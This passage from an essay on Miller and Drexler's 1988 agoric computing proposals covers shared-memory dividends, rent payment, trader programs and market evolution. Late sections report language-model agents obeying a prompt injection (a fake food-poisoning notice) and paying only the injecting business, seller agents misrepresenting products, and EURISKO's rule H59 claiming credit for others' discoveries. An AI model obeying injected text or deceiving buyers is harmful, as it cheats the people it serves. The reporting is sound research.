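The result changes if the other clients misjudge their use. If they forecast O uses in total and make o, the net cost is lowest when

N_j = (2n_j + o − O) / (1 + o/O)

When O and o are equal, the right-hand side is n_j, so honesty is best. But suppose the others forecast ten uses and make five. The client that will use the consultant five times now does best to report

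(10 + 5 − 10) / (1 + 5/10) = 3⅓

Honesty is therefore the best reply to accurate forecasts, but it is not a *dominant strategy*, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Honest bidding in a single second-price sale is a dominant strategy. The best lie also depends on how many times the client will use the consultant. Given the same forecasts, a client that will use it 20 times should report 23⅓.

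A client gains little by lying in this example. The smaller client pays 4.44 credits if it honestly reports 5, and 4.38 if it reports 3⅓. Even when it is honest, it benefits from the others' mistake, since it would have paid 5 if they had been right. The others pay 5.56 for the same number of uses. Everything above the consultant's fee goes back to the clients, so any loss to one client is a gain to another.

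Drexler and Miller also thought that clients would rarely know enough to lie profitably, because a client has no direct way to infer the others' forecasts. But a client that keeps records can infer them indirectly. In the honest row of the table, the client pays 5 credits and its dividend rises by 0.5, so the forecasts must add up to 5 / 0.5 = 10, of which 5 are its own. The number of dividends it receives then shows how often everyone used the consultant. This comes too late for the current round, but it could reveal a bias that lasts for many rounds.

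The formula breaks down if the others forecast zero. A client that then reports a hundredth of a use pays the whole fee of 10 credits and sets the surcharge at 1,000 credits per use. In theory, the client makes a large profit, because the formula is derived by treating the number of uses as independent of the surcharge. Real users would switch to a rival or to another copy of the same program. A consultant that expects new clients can also act as its own client, paying part of the fee and earning the dividends.

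Clients that expect very little use may not find it worthwhile to take part. If the forecasts total eight uses but there are ten, the surcharge is 1.25 credits per use, and the clients that paid the 10-credit fee collect 12.50. The extra 2.50 helps cover their costs of taking part.

### Letting old dividends fade

The simple version has a problem if the consultant collects retainers for years. Every round adds to the dividends, so the surcharge rises without limit. The practical version shrinks the old dividend before adding the new amount:

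new dividend = old dividend × e^(−WL) + F × N_j / S²

Here L is the time since the last round and W sets how quickly dividends fade. Uses in the near future now matter more to a client than distant ones. If it uses the consultant at a steady rate, its best forecast is approximately

N_j = uses per hour / W

With W at 0.1 per hour, a dividend halves about every seven hours, and a client that makes two uses an hour should report a forecast of 20. If the clients together make 20 uses an hour, their forecasts add up to 200. With retainers of 10 credits an hour, the surcharge settles at about half a credit, which is the hourly cost divided by the hourly uses.

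A fading dividend never reaches zero, so the consultant would have to keep an account for every client it ever had. Drexler and Miller suggested freezing a dividend once it becomes very small and deleting it at a random time. If the chance of deletion is right, the former client receives the same amount on average as it would if the dividend kept fading. They used the same principle to charge small processes by random sampling.

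The forecasts also help with planning. In the last example, the consultant can expect 200 × 0.1 = 20 uses an hour. If it queries a database in half of those uses, it can base its own forecast to the database on ten queries an hour. Forecasts of a rise in demand could spread through the whole system this way, even though each object receives only its own clients' reports.

Drexler and Miller had no rule for revising such forecasts that would remain stable in rings of objects or against clever, self-interested objects. They also left open how to set W and what a client should report before it has any experience. Even so, they expected the algorithm to outlast their other storage defaults, and compared it to scaffolding that becomes "a structural member" of the building.

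### Getting the money there in time

The dividend algorithm determines what each client owes. Drexler and Miller added three rules to ensure the money arrives before the landlord evicts any program.

Under the *retainer-fee algorithm*, an object divides its ordinary bills among its clients in proportion to their forecasts. A client that doesn't pay in full within a time limit drops out of the round, and the others cover the shortfall. If three clients share a $30 bill equally and one doesn't pay, the other two each pay another $5 and earn extra dividends in return. Each repeat round has at least one fewer client, so there are at most three rounds of bills for three clients.

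If this fails, the object follows the *alert algorithm* and sends alerts. Several clients may pay at once, so an object that receives the money cancels its other requests and returns any payment it doesn't need. Once the rent is paid, thanks travel back along the path the money took, and each object on that path can forget the alert. Every object keeps a small sum for handling alerts. Drexler and Miller compare this to carrying a quarter for an emergency phone call, and using the call to ask for another quarter as well.

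A long chain of objects alone can make the money arrive too late, and handling only one alert at a time in each object adds to the delay. Drexler and Miller never ran their code for alerts, so they had no measurements of how often the money would arrive too late.

The *base-demand algorithm* produces the cost estimates that objects circulate to plan their reserves. An object adds its own rent to the costs that its consultants report to it, and divides the total, its *base demand*, among its clients. A large enough reserve, not counting the money for alerts, is

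base demand × own rent period + sum of (each consultant's share × its rent period)

Suppose an object pays rent of 3 credits an hour and one consultant reports a share of 1 credit an hour. The object's base demand is then 4 credits an hour. If its own rent period is 5 hours and the consultant's is 20 hours, the reserve is 4 × 5 + 1 × 20 = 40 credits. The 1 × 20 term covers the worst case, in which consultants with long rent periods all send their bills at once.

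The estimates can be badly wrong in a ring. In the earlier ring of A, B and C, only A owed rent, 6 credits per period, and an outside client D paid half of B's bill. If D's forecast gives it only a tenth share, nine-tenths of the estimate goes round the ring again each time, and B's base demand settles at 60. A new client might see this figure and go elsewhere, although it could never owe more than 6. The objects could correct the error if they detected the ring, but detecting it would reveal which objects use which. It was another open question how little they could reveal and still fix the problem.

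Consultants also gain by understating their costs, since a low estimate attracts clients. Drexler and Miller compare this to contractors who win a job with a low estimate and then exceed it once the customer has spent too much to switch. They thought a better method might reward accurate cost estimates and penalize bad ones, as the dividend algorithm does for forecasts of use, but they did not design one.

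### Why clients would trust the accounts

The account so far assumes that the consultant follows the rules, but the consultant also handles the money, so it could keep some of the dividends or report fewer uses than it received. A client could also learn private information by comparing the identifiers on alerts from different consultants, since matching identifiers mean that the alerts concern the same distressed object.

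Drexler and Miller therefore needed "initial strategies for trust". In the simplest, an object trusts whichever objects its programmer tells it to trust. A programming environment would supply standard objects for billing and dividends, and programs by different authors would use copies of them. The copies could recognize one another by their unforgeable identities and cooperate fully, while dealing more cautiously with everything else. Trust would then rest on a small set of standard programs instead of thousands of separate ones, but a bug in one of the standard programs could affect everyone. An author who writes a different billing method would have to earn trust some other way, for instance by posting a bond, building a reputation or paying an agency to certify the program.

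Copies of one program could pool their cash, so that a temporary shortage in one would not set off an alert. The paper compares them to polyps in a colony, which share genes and often a digestive tract, and so all their food. If the market rewards a program for the combined success of its copies, no copy gains by cheating another. A program whose copies used the common fund to keep garbage in memory would have higher costs than its competitors.

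### How later systems charged for shared memory

No one appears to have published an implementation of the dividend algorithm or a later analysis of its incentives. Researchers who later worked on the same question chose other methods.

The designers of Mungi, an experimental operating system from the University of New South Wales, decided against the 1988 proposal. In *Resource Management in the Mungi Single-Address-Space Operating System*, Heiser, Lam and Russell (1997) wrote that it would be interesting to see such a system in action, but they objected to its overhead and suspected that programs would constantly have to "play the markets". They objected mainly to the accounting required whenever a program gained or released storage. In Mungi, whoever creates an object names one bank account to pay its rent, and a background program collects it about once a day.

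This avoids dividing the bill, since one account pays and everyone else uses the object for free. In return, the account holder may delete anything charged to the account. Heiser and colleagues show why this right matters by describing an attack on Unix systems that limit each user's disk space. One user makes hidden links to another's files, so the victim can no longer remove them and they continue to count against the victim's limit. Mungi's rule protects the payer from this, but an object's other users depend on the payer's goodwill and have no standard way to contribute.

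Memory that several programs share at the same time raises the same problem. In *A Resource Management Framework for Priority-Based Physical-Memory Allocation* (2002), Cheung and Heiser criticized a design for the IRIX operating system that charged shared memory to a common pool. The charge in effect fell on everyone, so a few groups of programs could share heavily at the expense of the rest.

One way to avoid false forecasts is to measure use instead of asking about it. *Operating System Support for General-Purpose Memory-Adaptive Applications* (Walfield, 2009) does this by rotating the ownership of each shared block of memory among its users according to how often they access it. A program that made three-quarters of the accesses would own the block, and be charged for it, about three-quarters of the time. This method is much simpler than the dividend algorithm and suits memory in constant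 use, but it would not pay for plans for an asteroid impact, which nobody accesses until they are needed.

Other researchers have studied sharing without payments. In *Fair and Efficient Memory Sharing*, Friedman, Gkatzelis and colleagues give an example with two users who each control half of a memory. Filling half the memory with a user's private file is worth 1 to that user, and filling it with a public file, which both can read, is worth 0.75 to each. If both store their private files, each gets 1. If they store different parts of the public file, each gets 1.5. But if one stores public data and the other stores private data, the first gets 0.75 and the second gets 1.75, so each has a reason to leave the public file to the other.

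Pu, Li and colleagues (2016) proved in *FairRide* that no policy for sharing such memory can have three desirable properties at once: users do at least as well as with a private share, nobody gains by lying, and no change could help one user without hurting another. Their system gives up some of the last property by delaying a user's access to data that the user's share of memory hasn't helped to store. It achieved 2.6 times the efficiency of separate memories. Friedman and colleagues report a later argument that it still fails to prevent free riding. They also showed that with two users, no method that is fair and rewards honesty can guarantee 91 percent efficiency, and they designed one that guarantees 83 percent.

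They assumed that payments would be unreasonable or infeasible, so their limits do not apply directly to the dividend algorithm, but its surcharge has a similar drawback. In the accurate version of the 10-credit example, an outside program pays 1 credit to use the consultant, even though this takes up no extra memory. If the use is worth only half a credit to the program, it goes without, and a benefit that would have added no rent is lost.

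## Can simple programs hold their own in a market?

A program must decide what to bid, forecast its needs and choose among suppliers to use the auctions and the dividend algorithm well. People make these decisions in human markets, but most objects in an agoric system would be far simpler than people, at least at first. *Markets and Computation* concedes that the success of human markets therefore proves little about markets of programs, and that the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone".

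### How little a trader needs to know

Miller and Drexler's main evidence came from laboratory experiments by the economist Vernon Smith. Smith's subjects traded in a double auction, with buyers raising their bids and sellers lowering their offers until the two met. Each buyer knew what a token was worth to them and each seller knew what one cost them, but they didn't know these figures for anyone else and could communicate only through bids and offers.

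In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) rerun a 1962 market of this kind with AI traders. It has 11 buyers, who value a token at $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers, whose costs cover the same range. At $2, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so $2 is the *equilibrium price*. If the six buyers with the highest values trade with the six sellers with the lowest costs, they gain a total of $7.50, the most this market can produce.

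*Efficiency* is the traders' actual gain divided by this maximum. If a buyer who values a token at $1.75 gets one instead of a buyer who values it at $2.50, the traders' total gain falls by 75 cents and efficiency drops to 90 percent. Smith's traders had no way to calculate the equilibrium price, but their average price moved from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth.

Because Smith's traders were people, Miller and Drexler also cited Spencer Star, who reported in 1986 that double auctions among programs with simple decision rules were comparably efficient. They argued further that since markets work in human society, and their own schemes for processor time and memory work at the lowest level of a computer, markets should work in between. This argument is weaker because nobody had yet run those schemes.

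Better evidence came five years later from Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the work began with a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon. The students found it hard to write such programs and asked their teachers for one to compete against. Gode and Sunder's program had one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn.

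In the published experiments, which Ladley (2012) reviews in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, groups of 12 traders used five different sets of values and costs. Markets of business students and of these random programs both came close to 99 percent efficiency. Programs that could also bid at a loss did worse. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found many bugs, but none changed the result.

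The auction itself largely sorts buyers by how much they value a token. If a seller is asking 80, a buyer who values the token at 160 will bid at least that much half the time, while a buyer who values it at 100 will do so only a fifth of the time. The buyer who values it more is therefore likely to get it first, even though neither program has a strategy for winning.

Simple programs can also do well against complicated ones. Miller, Palmer and Rust (John Miller, not Mark) studied double auctions among many different trading programs. The markets were nearly 100 percent efficient, and a simple rule of thumb made more money than programs that used statistical forecasts or sophisticated learning.

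### Efficient trades at unreliable prices

An agoric system also needs informative prices, and random traders are much worse at producing them. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when the supply and demand curves are not mirror images of each other.

Suppose 20 machines can each sell an hour of processor time at a cost of 50 credits, and only five programs want one. Competition should push the price down to about 50, but random sellers ask for anything between 50 and 200, so nearly every sale is above 50. *Markets and Computation* expected idle computers to be almost free to use. With random sellers, the high price would lead programs to leave those machines idle.

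Prices also jump about from one trade to the next. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, compared the typical spread of prices within a trading period, measured by the standard deviation. It was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. A program that learned from earlier bids achieved 1.74. It estimates how likely each possible bid is to succeed and chooses the one with the highest

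expected gain = (value − bid) × chance of acceptance

If a token is worth 100 and bids of 60, 70 and 80 have chances of 50, 75 and 90 percent of being accepted, the expected gains are 20, 22.5 and 18, so the program bids 70. Cliff and Bruten also found that simple learning brought prices much closer to those of human markets. Simple programs can produce useful prices, but they need some learning from experience.

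Gjerstad and Shachat also reject the claim that the auction's rules alone make the random market efficient. Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint, but an auctioneer couldn't enforce it, because he doesn't know what a token is worth to a buyer. The buyer has to know the value and refuse to pay more. In Gode and Sunder's model, traders could also keep drawing new random prices until one led to a trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough for efficiency, and that learning helps a great deal.

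The hardest of these conditions for the 1988 proposal to meet is probably knowing the value. The experimenters gave every trader an exact figure, but a program bidding for processor time has to work out what finishing a second earlier is worth. The tokens were also identical, so traders didn't have to judge whether one seller's were better than another's.

### Business agents

For services that differ, Miller and Drexler proposed letting simple objects delegate their market decisions to *business agents*, separate objects that specialize in pricing or in choosing suppliers. Programmers could instead shelter simple objects inside large, sophisticated ones, but then small objects could never sell their services on the open market.

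The main example is a lookup table, which stores items under labels, as a phone book stores numbers under names. A programmer can build one in many ways that give the same answers but use different amounts of memory and time. Usually the programmer picks one way while writing the code, and it stays fixed. Under the proposal, the program would instead ask a lookup-table agent for a table, much as a house buyer goes to an estate agent.

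The agent can start by supplying a trial table that records how the program uses it. Suppose a compact table takes up 10 kilobytes and needs 4 milliseconds per lookup, while a fast one takes up 100 kilobytes and needs 1 millisecond. Processor time costs 0.001 cents per millisecond, and the program makes 400 lookups an hour. The hourly costs in cents are:

| Memory rent per kilobyte | Compact table | Fast table |
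|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | **1.4** |
| 0.02 | **1.8** | 2.4 |

The agent first chooses the fast table. When the rent doubles, the compact one becomes 0.6 cents an hour cheaper. If moving the data costs 3 cents, the switch recovers that cost after five hours. The program that uses the table keeps sending the same messages and needs no information about the switch.

If somebody invents a better table, its seller can pay lookup-table agents to test it. Programs could then benefit from a table invented after they were written, or even after they started running.

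Prices can also change how programs use a table. If any program can write to a table, the table has to stay on one machine so that all programs read the same version. This makes reading slow for distant programs. The table could charge a high retainer fee for the right to write. Programs that rarely write would give up the right, and once no program held it, every reader could have a local copy.

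Miller and Drexler argue that an object with several agents is still simple in what it does, and that only the decisions about cost are complicated. Many objects can also share one agent and divide its costs. A more serious problem than this complexity is that an agent may not serve its client. Since sellers can pay an agent to test their tables, they can also pay it to recommend bad ones.

### Who chooses the agents?

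Clients therefore need to choose their agents well, and *Markets and Computation* assigns this job to another agent, called a *manager*, which also selects suppliers, sets prices and negotiates contracts. But the manager must also be chosen, and so must whatever chooses it.

The regress can stop at any level, because a programmer can give an object a fixed manager when creating it. The object keeps that manager, but other objects have different ones. Objects with poor managers pay more or get worse service, and competition tends to eliminate them. The system can therefore improve even if no object ever evaluates its own manager.

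This solves the logical problem, but selection may be slow. In the lookup-table example, a poor manager wastes 0.6 cents an hour, which could easily go unnoticed among a program's other costs. Competition is best at weeding out managers that make large or frequent mistakes.

### Reputations, bonds and disguised testers

To choose well, managers need to know how suppliers have behaved. They can use a *negative* reputation system to identify suppliers to avoid, but it fails if new names are easy to get, since a supplier that cheats its clients can return under another name. With a *positive* system, managers look for suppliers with good reputations, so a supplier gains nothing by taking a new name. This system requires only that no object can impersonate another, which the unforgeable identities in the 1988 design guarantee.

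Positive reputations make it hard for newcomers to get started, because they have no record to show. Miller and Drexler suggested that a newcomer could post a cash bond, which it would lose if its service was bad. To deter cheating, the bond has to be large enough that

bond × chance of losing it after cheating > gain from cheating

If a supplier can save 6 cents by doing a job badly and has a one-in-three chance of being caught, the bond must be more than 18 cents. Both sides also have to trust somebody to hold the money and judge the work. A newcomer with no money can't post a bond, so it would need a backer.

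Other objects could sell ratings of suppliers. A rating service would buy from a supplier while posing as an ordinary customer, to get a typical sample. Ordinary customers would benefit from passing for testers, who would get better service. Identities can't be forged, so the most either can do is stay anonymous. Since the supplier can't tell them apart, it has an incentive to serve every customer well. The same method can test the rating services.

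How these services would make money is less clear. *Markets and Computation* warns elsewhere that knowledge often spreads after the first sale without earning its producer anything more. A supplier's rating is short and easy to copy, so the first buyer could pass it on to everyone else.

Malone had hoped that programs would never take advantage of one another, which would make all these precautions unnecessary. Miller and Drexler objected that different programmers have conflicting interests, and that programs may come to cheat even if no programmer told them to. This could happen if programs vary automatically and only market success decides which survive. The possibility is now easier to study, because developers train language models rather than writing their rules line by line.

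### Language models as customers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which language models acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged restaurants, received offers and paid for one. An order that was missing even one required item or feature was worth nothing to the customer.

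When the directory returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu but ignored the other requirements. This supports the 1988 expectation that an agent can learn what its client needs to know by exchanging messages with suppliers.

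Customers did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, no matter how many they could see.

They also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. In the least biased case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

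This undermines an assumption behind much of the 1988 proposal. Competition eliminates bad suppliers and poor managers only if buyers compare offers. If buyers take the first acceptable offer, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its price. This may be easy to correct. An ordinary program could collect offers for a minute, have the language model check which ones meet the customer's needs, and pick the cheapest of those. It would be a business agent in the 1988 sense, a simple program that makes market decisions for a more intelligent one.

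The models varied widely in how well they resisted manipulation. Some businesses advertised false awards or invented reviews. Others used *prompt injection*, which hides instructions to the customer's agent inside ordinary text, such as a fake emergency notice saying that rival restaurants had closed because of food poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used the injection.

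Encapsulation should let an object receive a message without having to trust it. Prompt injection gets around this protection without breaking encapsulation, because the text arrives as a legitimate message and a vulnerable model treats it as a command. Capabilities can limit how much money such a model can spend, but they can't ensure that it spends the money well.

All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers better. The market had no reputations or bonds, and the agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment didn't test the remedies Miller and Drexler proposed.

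### Language models in Smith's auction

Struski and colleagues used newer models, and put them in the kind of market that Miller and Drexler had cited as evidence. Each model played all 22 traders for five rounds, with instructions to maximize profit, and the experiment ran ten times per model. The fifth round turned out as follows, beside Smith's result with people:

| Traders | Trades (equilibrium: 6) | Average price (equilibrium: $2.00) | Spread of prices around equilibrium | Efficiency |
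|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

The smallest model did best, and it was the only one whose prices steadily approached equilibrium. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers a cent at a time and never closed the gap, so many profitable trades did not happen. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

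Gode and Sunder's random programs reached about 99 percent in other markets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results support Miller and Drexler's view that a trader needs very little intelligence, and they suggest that more intelligence can even be a hindrance. Holding out for a better price may make sense for a program's owner, but when all the programs in a market do it, they can waste most of their time haggling.

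Other experiments support the same conclusion. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that language models bargaining over supplies took 2.98 rounds on average, while theory predicted 1.25. Extra rounds add to the cost of each transaction, so a trade must be larger to be worthwhile. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) had language models trade electricity in repeated double auctions. At the start, the models traded more than random bidders or a simple learning program, which first had to experiment with prices. But when every trader was a language model, the sellers gradually pushed prices above equilibrium and took a growing share of the gains.

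### Dishonest sellers and forfeited deposits

The 1988 suspicion of other people's programs also looks justified. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers chose whether to make a high- or low-quality product and how to advertise it. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then gave a thumbs up or down that later buyers could see.

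Sellers misrepresented their products when only these ratings restrained them, although nobody had programmed them to cheat. Ratings have a similar weakness among people. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 percent before sellers left the site, presumably because departing sellers have little use for a good reputation.

In a second version, sellers could attach a deposit to their claims, much like the bond Miller and Drexler had proposed. A buyer could pay a fixed fee to challenge a claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. A deposit larger than the fee gives buyers a reason to check, so the shop doesn't have to detect fraud itself. Deposits reduced deception and left buyers and sellers better off overall, even when messages about financial trouble pressured sellers to cheat.

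This is good evidence that bonds work when somebody can check the goods. Checking was easy in the simulation because every product was either high or low quality and a challenge revealed which. A bond on legal advice would need a judge who could recognize bad advice, and the judge's fee might be more than the advice was worth.

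## Would a market breed better programs than other kinds of evolution?

Competition can weed out poor managers even if nobody evaluates them. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler wanted to take this further and let programs vary, copy themselves and compete until they surpassed anything people could design. Evolution had already produced human bodies and languages without a designer. Evolution doesn't have to be slow or random, since people improve tools and scientific theories by inventing something plausible and discarding it if it fails.

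Evolution favours whatever succeeds under the rules of its environment, which may be of no use to anyone else. A tank of fish and algae evolves, for example, but it solves hardly any problems for its owner. Miller and Drexler therefore looked for rules under which the successful programs would also be the useful ones.

### Suckers, con men and Tit for Tat

Miller and Drexler started with Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, two programs choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. In a single round, a program scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. But each pair in the tournaments played about 200 rounds, so a program could respond to the other's earlier moves.

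Tit for Tat, a very simple program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move. Miller and Drexler compared it with a "sucker", which always cooperates, and a "con man", which always cheats. Over 200 rounds, the program on the left scores:

| | Against a sucker | Against Tit for Tat | Against a con man |
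|---|---|---|---|
| Sucker | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Con man | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

The con man strategy narrowly beats Tit for Tat when the two meet. Miller and Drexler ran a simulation to see which would last, in which a strategy's total score determined how many copies it had in the next generation. Con men multiplied at first by exploiting suckers. As suckers became rare, con men mostly met Tit for Tat or one another and scored about 200. Tit for Tat scored 600 against its own copies, so the con men died out.

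An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rival can displace once it is common. Suckers fail this test because con men can invade. Con men can resist a lone Tit for Tat, which scores 199 against them while they score 200 against each other. But if Tit for Tat makes up a share p of the population, it does better than the con men when

600p + 199(1 − p) > 204p + 200(1 − p)

This is true once p exceeds 1/397, or about a quarter of one percent. Miller and Drexler concluded that the stable strategy in this game is to be "nice and retaliatory", which means never cheating first but punishing anyone who does. It stays stable only if enough of the population retaliates. Suckers score as well as Tit for Tat when no con men are around, so their share of the population can grow. By the scores in the table, con men can invade again once suckers make up about half the population.

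### Predators and customers

Miller and Drexler call the stable strategy in biology "teeth and armor". Animals get food mainly by taking it from other organisms, so predators evolve better ways to attack and prey evolve better ways to escape. Plants have arms races too. Trees grow huge trunks to rise above their neighbours' shade, although a low carpet of grass or moss would catch the same sunlight.

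An ideal market has three rules that biology lacks:

1. No program can seize another's property. Encapsulation enforces this.
2. No program can use another's identity. In nature, mimicry is common, which makes it hard for an organism to benefit from a good reputation.
3. Only a currency's mint can issue it, and every payment takes from one account exactly what it adds to another.

Under these rules, a program can get another's resources only by offering something in return. It can still commit fraud, and in a new market, fraudulent sellers will profit from careless buyers. But careful buyers do better than careless ones, and as they become more common, the fraudulent sellers lose their income. Miller and Drexler therefore expected the stable strategy to be "productive and wary". Checking every purchase takes a lot of resources, so wary buyers rely partly on suppliers' reputations.

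Miller and Drexler thought human markets were mostly cooperative, despite their very imperfect rules. If trade were as common in biology as it is in markets, they wrote, crocodiles would have orthodontists and psychiatrists as well as birds to clean their teeth. Part of their evidence was that ecology textbooks show networks of predators and prey, while economics textbooks show networks of trade. That evidence is rather weak, since it mainly shows what each field studies.

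Software offers better evidence of what happens without property. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, describes Tierra, a simulated world of programs that copy themselves. Early on, one kind of program lost almost half its code and ran its neighbours' code instead. It could reproduce almost twice as fast as its hosts because it had only half as much to copy. In an agoric system, a host could have charged for the use of its code or refused it.

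Markets also have an advantage when a program has to get worse before it can get better. Suppose a new design will run slowly for a month and then outperform everything else. Under biological evolution, competitors would probably eliminate it during that month, but in a market, an investor who understands the design can pay its costs until it succeeds.

### The rule that took credit for everything

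EURISKO, Lenat's program for revising its own rules of thumb, shows how evolution can go wrong inside a computer, even in a capable program. Lenat applied it to fields including circuit design and elementary mathematics, and its fleets of imaginary warships won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules.

Every rule in EURISKO had a score, and rules with higher scores got more of the processor's time. Some rules created new rules or changed the scores of existing ones, and a rule could earn a high score by helping to produce something valuable. In *EURISKO*, Lenat recalls that one of the first rules the program invented, H59, quickly reached a score of 999 out of 1,000. He and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why H59 was so valuable. After watching it closely, they found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery,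 H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

This was hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard in it. Lenat finally put a small part of the code at a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify. EURISKO also invented a rule to delete every rule it had invented. That rule happened to be among the first it deleted, which solved the problem.

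Miller and Drexler thought Lenat's protection was too restrictive. To stop such parasites completely, he would have had to freeze every rule that could award a score, which would have prevented the system from ever improving its scoring. Banning rules from rewarding themselves would not be enough, because two rules could reward each other. A rule could also pass some of its processor time to another rule that kept giving it high scores, which would give the scoring rule more influence and lead to more high scores.

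### Money that no loop can create

Their solution was to replace scores with conserved money. For any group of programs, however they are connected,

change in the group's money = payments from outside − payments to outside

Suppose two useless rules have 100 credits each and pay each other 50 credits every round for imaginary discoveries. Each also pays the machine 1 credit per round for processor time. The payments between them cancel out, so each loses 1 credit per round and is bankrupt after 100 rounds. The same would happen if they paid each other 50,000 credits on paper. Nobody has to detect the arrangement or understand what the rules do, just as a landlord can evict a ring of abandoned objects without knowing that they form a ring.

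Conservation only partly solves the problem of H59, which collected credit for other rules' work, but it does give those rules an incentive to exclude it. In EURISKO, adding a name to a discovery did not reduce the other discoverers' credit. If two rules shared a payment of 30 credits, a third name would reduce each share from 15 credits to 10. Encapsulation would let the two rules keep H59 off the list.

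A closed system of this kind needs money from outside, because the programs pay for memory and processor time and someone has to put that money back into circulation. What the outside funder pays for defines the problem that the programs evolve to solve. Lenat used protected rules to judge his system's intermediate steps, but Miller and Drexler wanted funders to reward only final results. Programs inside the market would decide which unfinished ideas to support, and would lose money if they chose badly. A program that invented other programs would earn royalties from them. In an open market, the funders would be the people who pay for software.

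### Programs that own their earnings

Human markets also evolve, but much of what evolves in them is ideas. A good method of managing a warehouse spreads when other firms imitate it, and the money it earns goes to the people who use it. The method itself can't own money or use it to spread further. Miller and Drexler called this an *indirect market*. In a *direct market*, the programs that vary and reproduce collect the rewards themselves and can spend them on processor time or on making copies.

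They gave three reasons to expect programs in a direct market to improve faster than business practices do:

- A computer can copy a program exactly, or change one detail and test the result. A firm that copies another's organization usually gets many details wrong.
- A successful program can immediately buy the resources to expand.
- Programs can agree in advance to pay a share of their profits to whatever created them. Human markets seldom reward a good idea for training entrepreneurs when those entrepreneurs later succeed, so people invest too little in such ideas.

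The first reason seems the strongest, but it doesn't require programs to own anything. A software company can copy a successful program, vary it and keep the profits. The case for a direct market therefore depends more on the third reason, and on whether programs can divide rewards among their creators better than people can.

### Fraud, slumps, monopoly and public goods

*Comparative Ecology* lists problems that its rules would not solve. Encapsulation stops theft with a simple check on each message, but there is no equally simple check for fraud, economic slumps, monopolies or a shortage of public goods, which benefit even those who don't pay for them. To detect every fraud, an official would have to understand every promise one program could make to another.

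Miller and Drexler proposed only one rule against fraud, a ban on impersonation, and left buyers to guard against the rest. They noted that economists disagreed about whether markets or governments cause slumps and monopolies. Since theory might not settle the question, they suggested building computational markets with no protection against slumps or monopolies and observing what happened.

They hoped that clever design would turn many public goods into ordinary ones, as the dividend algorithm does for shared consultants. For the rest, they considered the legal scholar Richard Epstein's 1985 principle that a government that takes property, including through taxes, must give back benefits of at least equal value.

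Suppose ten programs must each pay 5 credits for a shared index. If nine of them value it at 8 credits and the tenth has no use for it, the nine gain 27 credits in total. They can refund the tenth program's 5 credits and still be 22 ahead. If the nine value the index at only 5 credits each, they gain nothing that could fund a refund, and the system should not build it. These values are hard to find out because a program can get a refund by claiming that the index is worthless to it. Epstein relied on courts, and Miller and Drexler thought the equivalent in software would be too complex to design and would have to evolve.

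Voting wouldn't work, because if each object had one vote, programs would create huge numbers of useless objects to vote for them. Miller and Drexler instead imagined competing legal environments, each with its own rules for trade. Programs would choose where to operate, and others would copy the more popular environments. Treaties could cover public goods shared between environments. This system might work well where buyers have a choice of sellers, but a monopolist could choose an environment with no rules against monopoly, and its customers would have to follow.

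If such laws proved too hard to enforce, Miller and Drexler would fall back on the simple market rules. They thought little might be lost by this, since nobody had yet proposed a strong example of a public good in computing. Supplier ratings come fairly close, because the first buyer can copy them for everyone else.

### The Hayek machine

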